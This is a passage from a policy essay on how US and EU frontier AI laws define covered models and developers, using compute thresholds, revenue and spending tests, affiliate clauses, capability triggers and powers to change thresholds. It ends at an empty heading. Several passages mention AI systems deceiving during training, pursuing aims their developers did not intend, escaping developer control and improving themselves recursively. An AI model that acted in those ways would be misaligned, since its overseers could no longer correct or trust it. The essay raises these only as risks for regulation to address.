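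Large training runs sometimes fail, and the developer then either goes back to a saved copy or starts again. SB 53 does not specify whether the wasted compute counts. Its definition refers to the compute with which a model "was trained", which seems to leave out a run that contributed nothing to the final weights. The EU guidelines separate a model's main run from the experiments before it. They describe a "large pre-training run" as the foundational run that builds general capabilities, and it may follow smaller experimental runs and precede fine-tuning (quoted in Clifford Chance, 2025). Leaving out experiments makes sense if compute is a proxy for what the model can do. However, experiments can teach a developer how to get more out of the main run, in which case they add to the model's capability without counting toward its compute total.

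**Continual learning.** A developer may keep training the same model after release. The state laws add later modifications to the original total, and nothing in their definitions resets the count. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and receives another 6 × 10^24 each month would cross the threshold in the fourth month, even if no single run looked like frontier training. Even the developer could easily miss this. SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require one.

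Most of these ambiguities matter only for models near a threshold. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is covered however the compute is counted. But developers near a threshold have the most to gain from a favourable method, and they do the counting themselves. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the firm's news service, Out-Law, that compute is a flawed metric and that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit it. Auditors can check a declared run against records. The Joint Research Centre's report treats undeclared runs as a separate challenge, because an inspector first has to discover that they happened.

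### Why legislators chose compute

Compute still appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it in advance and more of it has generally meant a more capable model, though how reliable that relationship remains is a separate question. *Legal Considerations* compares compute with the number of parameters and the size of the training data set, and reports that many consider it the best of the three because it tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate.

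Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms without a separate test of their size. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill for developers of the most powerful and expensive models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists clear thresholds that reach few firms as an advantage, but raises the concern that a developer just below 10^26 has none of the duties that apply just above it.

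California's earlier bill, SB 1047, shows how much a definition's reach can depend on the conditions attached to its compute threshold. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to cover future models that reached the same ability with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced that test with a cost requirement. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

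*Legal Considerations* notes that the new condition changed nothing in the short term, because training above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But it would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million over a few years, a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The Senate's version, by contrast, would have covered more models as methods improved. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

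New York made a similar change. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the RAISE Act originally combined 10^26 operations with the same $100 million training cost, before the final version adopted California's definition. Removing the cost condition made the compute threshold stricter over time, since a run above 10^26 operations now counts even if it costs less than $100 million. Neither state restored a test like the Senate's performance test.

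### How many developers are over the line

Nobody has published an official count of models above the American threshold of 10^26. In October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) cited a forecast from the research group Epoch AI that around ten models would exceed it by 2026.

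Estimates from 2026 are not much more exact. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to "only a handful" of models, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the Illinois law probably covers a handful of developers. The number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train several models above the threshold.

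The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and the total must be higher now because it includes every model above 10^26.

One reason for the vagueness is that companies seldom disclose their training compute. An article on JD Supra observed that few had publicly said they were over 10^26 operations. SB 53 does little to change this. Its transparency reports must give a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its training compute, and no provision requires developers below the threshold to prove it. Outsiders can estimate the compute of a model like Llama because Meta published the inputs to the calculation, but they have much weaker evidence when a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training data.

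The first year of SB 53 therefore provides mostly indirect evidence of which developers think the law covers them. Anthropic clearly does, since it published a framework in December 2025 expressly to comply with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That is consistent with all five expecting some law to cover them, but it doesn't show that each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

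Publishing a framework is weak evidence in any case, because companies did so before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere, and many of the policies began as voluntary commitments. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would apply to were "basically already doing these things". If so, they had little reason to dispute whether the law covered them, and a first year without disputes is a poor test of how well the definition would work under heavier duties.

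California is still deciding whether its rules cover the right companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this question among the choices the state faces in carrying out the act. The California Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions until June 2026 and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. New York may provide better information about the largest developers, because it will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

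## Definitions based on the size and spending of the firm

A compute threshold identifies a developer by one of its models. A law can also identify a developer by its size, as SB 53 does when it reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier laws should mainly cover large AI developers as organisations and rely much less on the properties of particular models. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025, a few months before SB 53 became law.

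### Risks that belong to the whole company

Entity-based rules in finance address dangers that come from a firm's activities in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several such dangers at AI developers. A company might discover a training method that makes models far more capable, guard it badly, and lose it to a foreign government, which then builds powerful models of its own. Rules about how the company tests and releases its models would not prevent this, because the thief took a method rather than a model. Nor would they stop a company from vetting new staff carelessly and hiring a saboteur, or from quietly abolishing the internal body meant to catch such failures.

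Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Dozens or hundreds of small models, each trained with too little compute to meet any threshold, can divide a task and work in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model. In another of their examples, the serious risk comes from connecting two of a developer's models, one that acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker one that has the dangerous knowledge.

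Internal use raises similar problems. A developer might set an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the staff, software and other models working alongside it. It might also use a model to build its next models or to watch for intruders. If that model's aims differed from what the developer intended, this one failure could spread through everything the company makes.

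These examples are good reasons for duties that apply to the whole company, but weaker reasons for basing the trigger on the company, because a law can pick out developers by their models and then regulate everything they do. SB 53 partly works this way, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. But the hybrid would not cover a developer that ran a swarm of small models and had never trained a large one.

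The argument for a company-based trigger rests mainly on stability. The paper counted five to ten American firms at the frontier and expected that group, and its spending, to change more slowly than the technology. In September 2024, the month of SB 1047's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to work on an answer. Training compute does not measure that extra time. Legislators who are not engineers would probably also notice more easily that a new company had started spending billions than that a new training method had made their threshold obsolete.

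A company-based trigger also avoids some hard questions about which models the law covers. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should inherit the first one's legal status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. If the law covers the developer because of its spending, nobody has to answer these questions, and the developer can report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or deploying.

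The paper also rejects use-based rules as the main alternative. Some of the dangers it discusses, such as a model learning to deceive people, would arise during training, and a customer could do little about them. Use-based rules can also burden a very large number of businesses. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

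### A spending line and a description of the work

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer what they call illustrative wording for their trigger. It defines the relevant research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on extensive and diverse data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling them to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems across many domains, and reason or adapt about as well as a typical human or better. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

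The sample therefore joins a function-based definition to a size band. The spending line alone would apply to any company with a large enough research budget, while the definition could apply to a graduate student if there were no spending line. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a size threshold without such a definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, but that the framework leaves "AI company" undefined. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection models could not tell whether it needed a charter.

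The sample wording covers foreseeable aims as well as stated ones, so a laboratory could not avoid the definition just by declaring a narrow research goal. It also counts planned spending, so the duties can begin before the company has trained anything, which keeps one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

Spending is also hard to count. A company that designs its own chips may pay less for the same computing than a rival that rents it. An engineer may divide the week between a language model and an advertising system, which makes it unclear how much of the salary to count. As with compute, these problems matter mostly for firms near the threshold, but they weaken the claim that a spending test is simpler to administer.

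The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts amounts "paid or incurred" however the company treats them in its books. If a developer pays $3 billion for training chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, only $600 million appears as an expense each year, but the bill counts the whole $3 billion at the time of purchase. The bill covers spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not on serving customers. A company that uses the same chips for training and for answering customers' questions would therefore have to divide the cost between the two uses.

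### Revenue, spending, or both

The financial tests in American laws and proposals differ in what they measure, the period they cover, and whether a firm must meet one condition or two.

SB 53 measures a firm's size only by its revenue in the previous calendar year. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, would also have put its heaviest duties on developers above 10^26 operations that earned at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, included a revenue threshold in its definition of "frontier developer," as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A firm below that threshold would have had none of a frontier developer's duties.

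The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, returned to defining a frontier developer by compute alone and used revenue and spending to divide frontier developers into tiers. A large frontier developer is one that had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it did. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An outside organisation licensed by the government would also assess whether that developer's framework was adequate.

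Spread evenly over three years, the lower tier's revenue test is about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's, and its spending test is about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Under the bill, the totals are also assessed on the first day of every month. Suppose a frontier developer that has already spent $1 billion launches its first product in January and earns $100 million a month. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 February under the bill, but not until the following January under SB 53.

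In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would cover developers above either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. Its examples were annual revenue of around $100 million and research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

The choice between "and" and "or" matters most for a laboratory with a lot of money and few customers. One such laboratory is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. It raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A hypothetical laboratory spends $500 million on AI development in its first year, $1.5 billion in its second and $2 billion in its third. It earns $10 million a year from consulting, and in the third year it trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. By the end of that year it has spent $4 billion and earned $30 million.

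| Rule or proposal | Money test | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Sample trigger of 2025 | $1 billion a year on defined research | Covered from the second year, before it trains the large model |
| Anthropic's proposal | About $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, per year | Meets the test in the second year, through spending |
| SB 53, heavier duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Not covered |
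| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, over 36 months | Not covered, $20 million short on revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, over 36 months | Not covered |

The laboratory would still have SB 53's lighter duties because of its compute. But neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to write a safety framework, even though it had spent four times the bill's lower spending threshold.

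Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also not cover the laboratory's model if the laboratory began selling access to it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system offered to others only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, even the largest company's latest model would fall outside the bill at launch, because it would not have earned anything yet.

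A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare firms that cannot afford to comply, or to concentrate on products that many people use. It is hard to justify for a laboratory with $4 billion to spend. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that has no customers, and a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has paid for it. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold is so small that almost any successful commercial developer would exceed it, so it would mainly exempt laboratories that had not yet started selling much.

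A revenue test can also cover a firm that a spending test would leave out. For example, a retail chain with $50 billion in annual sales might have a research subsidiary that spends $300 million over three years and trains one model just above 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts the parent's sales, so the subsidiary is a large frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act it is an ordinary frontier developer, because its group has not spent enough on AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would not cover it. California's result seems better if the danger comes from the model, since a rich parent can pay for safeguards, but a spending test is more appropriate if the danger comes from running a very large research operation.

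### The revised FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act together, but Trahan has since rewritten it. She released a section-by-section summary of the new version on 19 November 2026. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the rewritten bill as one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress and noted that Obernolte had not formally joined it.

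The reported changes concern other parts of the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Such self-improvement is one of the company-wide risks Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, since it can arise before a company releases anything.

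None of these accounts mentions a change to the revenue and spending tests, or confirms that Trahan kept them. The lack of any reported change is weak evidence that the July tests are still in the bill, because a short news report could easily leave out a new dollar figure. The figures could also change later, because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers.

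### Covering companies by name

Legislators often have particular companies in mind when they choose these numbers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. A law could instead name those companies, so that nobody would have to measure compute or audit spending and every company would know whether it was covered.

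The White House has come close to this with its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Tam lists in *United States* among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

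Two of the six are better known for other products. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, though it also trains and publishes models, and SpaceX is on the list because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. A list written in 2025 would have named xAI, and someone would have had to decide whether the obligation passed to SpaceX. A definition based on function or spending would have applied to whichever firm was doing the work, without an amendment.

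Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. Both develop their own models and are rich enough to pass any of the financial tests above, so either would fall under the FRONTIER Act's upper tier if it trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent enough on AI. The list also omits DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer, as expected for promises made to an American president. The hypothetical laboratory with $4 billion would be missing too, unless the White House noticed it and it chose to sign.

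The omissions are less serious in a voluntary scheme, which can bind only companies that agree to join. A compulsory list would need a way to add newcomers, and whoever added them would need a reason for choosing one company over another. That reason would have to refer to the company's models, spending or activities, and once published, it would amount to an ordinary trigger. A list may therefore work best as a published record of the firms that meet some other test.

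### Splitting a company to stay below the line

A test based on a firm's size depends on what counts as one firm. A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year on frontier research could move half the work into a second company with the same owners. Each company would then spend $900 million, and neither would exceed the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. Splitting is less effective for avoiding a compute threshold, because the total number of operations used to train a model is the same whichever company pays for them.

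The usual solution is to combine the figures for affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have a common controller. SB 53 does this for revenue, and the FRONTIER Act does it for revenue and spending. Under such a clause, each half of the divided developer would count as spending $1.8 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan did not include an affiliate clause in their sample but list four legal techniques that deal with the same problem. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible, usually because the owners have abused its separate legal identity. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they share management and operations. Banking law uses tests of common control, which resemble affiliate clauses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be especially obvious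 in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

They are probably right that a regulator would notice if a leading laboratory suddenly became two, but the regulator could respond only if the law allowed it, as the Federal Reserve learned when it tried to regulate nonbank banks. Veil-piercing is also slow and uncertain, since a judge usually has to find abuse after the event. It suits a claim for damages better than a duty to publish a safety framework before releasing a model. An affiliate clause applies in advance and does not require proof of bad faith, so a frontier law has good reason to include one.

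The affiliate clause needs careful wording. SB 53 counts both direct and indirect control. The July FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a company that owns the developer through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret the clause to include direct owners anyway. But the Supreme Court's decision on nonbank banks shows the risk of relying on others to fix a definition.

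The bill also does not define "control". Suppose a large technology company owns 40 percent of a laboratory, has no power to choose its directors, and gives it free use of a data centre. The laboratory's totals might not include the investor's revenue and spending. They might also leave out the computing, because the laboratory has not paid for it. The Bank Holding Company Act treats 25 percent of a class of voting shares as control, and lets the Federal Reserve find a "controlling influence" below that level. Legislators could use either rule for AI developers, though a low percentage would also cover some investors who have no say in how a laboratory runs its research.

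### When dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about their approach covering too few developers. Dangerous capabilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They concede that regulating the largest developers might then be inadequate, but they think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would still pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training, and governments would need to understand them.

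They admit to having no good answer for the developers their definition leaves out. They suggest that a separate set of entity-based rules might cover smaller firms building systems with, for example, serious biological risks, if there were few enough of these firms to manage, but they doubt that this would stay true for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using frontier models for defence.

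A spending trigger and a compute trigger leave different models uncovered. A spending trigger can cover a small model if its developer spends more than $1 billion a year, but not an identical model from a company that spends $50 million.

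## Definitions based on what a model can do, and powers to change coverage

A law that applied to models based on their abilities could treat identical models alike, regardless of who built them or how much they cost. The EU AI Act includes a capability-based definition, although in practice its compute threshold mostly determines which models are covered. Several bills before the US Congress also refer to dangerous capabilities, but few use capability to decide who is covered.

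### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones.

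This test compares a model with its rivals instead of with a fixed level of danger. Suppose that in 2026 a model scores 70 out of 100 on a trusted measure of help with biological weapons, and the best models score about the same. By 2028 the best models score 95. The older model gives an attacker as much help as before, but its provider can now argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. That result makes sense if defences have improved in the meantime, as they may in computer security, where companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find, but it makes less sense for a pathogen with no vaccine.

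The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must decide whether the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
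- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
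- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion directly measures what a model can do. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe its customers. The Act gives no formula for combining them, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, but the Commission could still designate it based on its size, training data and test results. DeepSeek could then ask for a reassessment after six months, but would have to give new reasons.

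The Commission does not appear to have designated any model this way, perhaps partly because its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models date only from August 2026. The power to designate probably has some effect even unused, because a provider just below 10^25 operations can't be sure of staying outside the rules. But nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission could gather the evidence for a designation, or whether the decision would survive a court challenge.

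### Capability in the bills before Congress

The clearest capability test in an American proposal is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes the sponsors' summary, which defines artificial superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition also covers systems capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying either kind of system.

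The first half of that definition leaves open which humans and which tasks count. A model might write software better than most professionals and still be worse than a teenager at some ordinary jobs. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough tasks becomes unacceptable. The second half is closer to the danger, but no laboratory can safely run a realistic test of whether its model could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from narrower tests, such as tests of hacking or persuasion.

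Vagueness matters more here than in a transparency law, because the penalties include breaking up companies and long prison sentences for executives. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A ban on *developing* such a system also raises a timing problem, since a company may not know it has built one until it has finished.

The AI Kill Switch Act's conditions for coverage are purely financial, according to Broadband Breakfast. However, the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes the bill's target in terms of capability, as systems "that can cause catastrophic harm".

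The sponsors of the other two major proposals describe their targets in general terms. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. These could be different models, because an older design may be dangerous without being advanced. For the SAFE AI Act, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs refers to "frontier artificial intelligence" and "frontier labs" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Jacobs adds that the bill will adapt as the technology changes. None of these phrases gives developers a test they could apply to their own models. A licensing law in particular needs such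 a test, because developers have to know whether to apply for a licence.

Other bills would have an agency write the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and then designate the covered models and developers. The words "or other" would allow the secretary to use a compute threshold instead. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would then examine those models, before release, for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Capability would affect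 whether a covered model could go on sale, but the Commerce Department would choose which models to cover.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also uses capability at a later stage. Compute and money determine whether a company is a large frontier developer. The company must then set its own risk thresholds and assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. This avoids the difficulty of writing a capability test into law, but it does not cover a dangerous model from a developer below the compute threshold.

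### Why capability is hard to use as a trigger

A developer has only limited evidence of a model's capabilities before training ends. It can make some predictions from smaller models and test saved copies of the model partway through training, but particular abilities are harder to predict than overall performance. Tests at the end of training can also miss capabilities, because users may later find better ways of prompting the model or connect it to tools that its developer never tried. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release.

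This matters most for duties that begin before release. A developer can't wait for test results before protecting the weights, because a thief could copy them the day training ends, or earlier. The same goes for the risk assessments that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants companies to complete them before training advanced models or using them internally.

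The tests are also in dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, argues that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. As a warning, the Institute cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

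Maldonado nevertheless recommends an approach similar to the one the Institute criticises. She wants Congress to direct CAISI to work with the private sector to develop a "dynamic" definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and to update it regularly. She may be right that a test written by specialists would stay useful for longer than a numerical threshold in a statute. But the companies know the most about measuring these capabilities and also have the most to gain from a lenient test, and her proposal doesn't resolve that conflict of interest.

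Even an agreed test would have some error. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least 60 percent of 200 hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate on such tasks is 62 percent. The model would fall below the threshold by chance about a quarter of the time. If its developer ran three tests, each with 200 new tasks, and reported only the lowest score, the model would avoid coverage nearly 60 percent of the time. Using more tasks would reduce the error, and counting every result would remove the benefit of repeating the test. A regulator would also have to keep the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train their models to do badly on them, but secrecy would make it hard to tell developers in advance exactly what the law covers.

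A more basic worry is that if duties begin when a company finds a dangerous capability, a developer might avoid them by not testing at all. It could also test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model one attempt at each task and no tools, when a determined attacker would allow it hundreds of attempts. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer avoiding tests to stay outside a law, but no law in force has given developers much reason to do so.

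American chemicals law had a similar problem for forty years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it did not require them to test most new chemicals before selling them. The Environmental Protection Agency generally needed some evidence of risk or wide exposure before it could order tests, and companies had little incentive to produce that evidence. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

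### Making developers test

The obvious reply is to require the tests and use a cruder trigger to decide who has to run them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in their 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers whose systems crossed a compute threshold to take part before putting those systems on the market.

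A two-stage rule of this kind can use a lower compute threshold than an ordinary frontier law, because wrongly covering a developer does less harm. The developer loses some time and money running a set of tests, but far less than if it had to write a safety framework, hire auditors and get approval for each release. Legislators could therefore require tests for models above, say, 10^25 operations, and reserve the heavier duties for those that turned out to be dangerous. The compute threshold would still be a proxy, however, and nobody would have to test a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations.

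The EU's presumption deals differently with the incentive not to test. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has all the duties that come with systemic risk even if it declines to test the model, and it can avoid those duties only with good evidence of the model's limits. Below the threshold, providers have a reason not to test, since the results could only help the Commission make a case for designation.

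Outside evaluation makes it harder for a developer to test half-heartedly. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, said private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearances matter because a good test of whether a model can help make a nuclear weapon may contain classified information.

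California may rely more on private evaluators. In autumn 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that state-licensed evaluators monitor every large frontier developer. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and would give the state their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove they complied with the rules, so a missing test would count against them. Wiblin supports the plan but concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors also think California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

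These proposals would make evaluations of the companies they cover more reliable, but they would do much less to find a dangerous model at a company that nobody had thought to cover. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models, whether their weights are open or closed. That phrase describes the right group of models, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is in the group. Choosing which models to test therefore requires a proxy, such as compute, a benchmark score or a resemblance to a model already known to be dangerous.

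### Who can move a threshold

If a law has to use a proxy, someone needs to be able to change the proxy as the technology changes. The EU, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have each dealt with this differently.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation from a state department | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
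| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |
| Aim of a change | To reflect the state of the art | To cover models at the frontier, and well-resourced developers | To cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others |
| Power to add one model below the threshold | Yes | No | No |

The Commission changes the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this period by three more. Article 51(3) names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, so the test could later depend less on compute.

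California officials can only recommend changes to which developers SB 53 covers. The bill originally let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that the bill's supporters removed this power, along with coverage of some foundation models below the compute threshold, to address opponents' concerns. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, so even a recommendation that the legislature accepted immediately would normally take a year to change anyone's duties. An urgent law can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

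The instructions in California (2025) also limit what the Department of Technology is likely to recommend. The department must propose definitions under which "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" applies to well-resourced companies. If the best models are eventually trained with 10^28 operations, the department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold, even though a model trained with 10^26 would be no safer than before. A small model with dangerous abilities might not be at the frontier in this sense. The department must also align its definitions with any federal definition, to the extent consistent with the act's purposes, so a federal threshold could shape California's.

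### A threshold that can only rise

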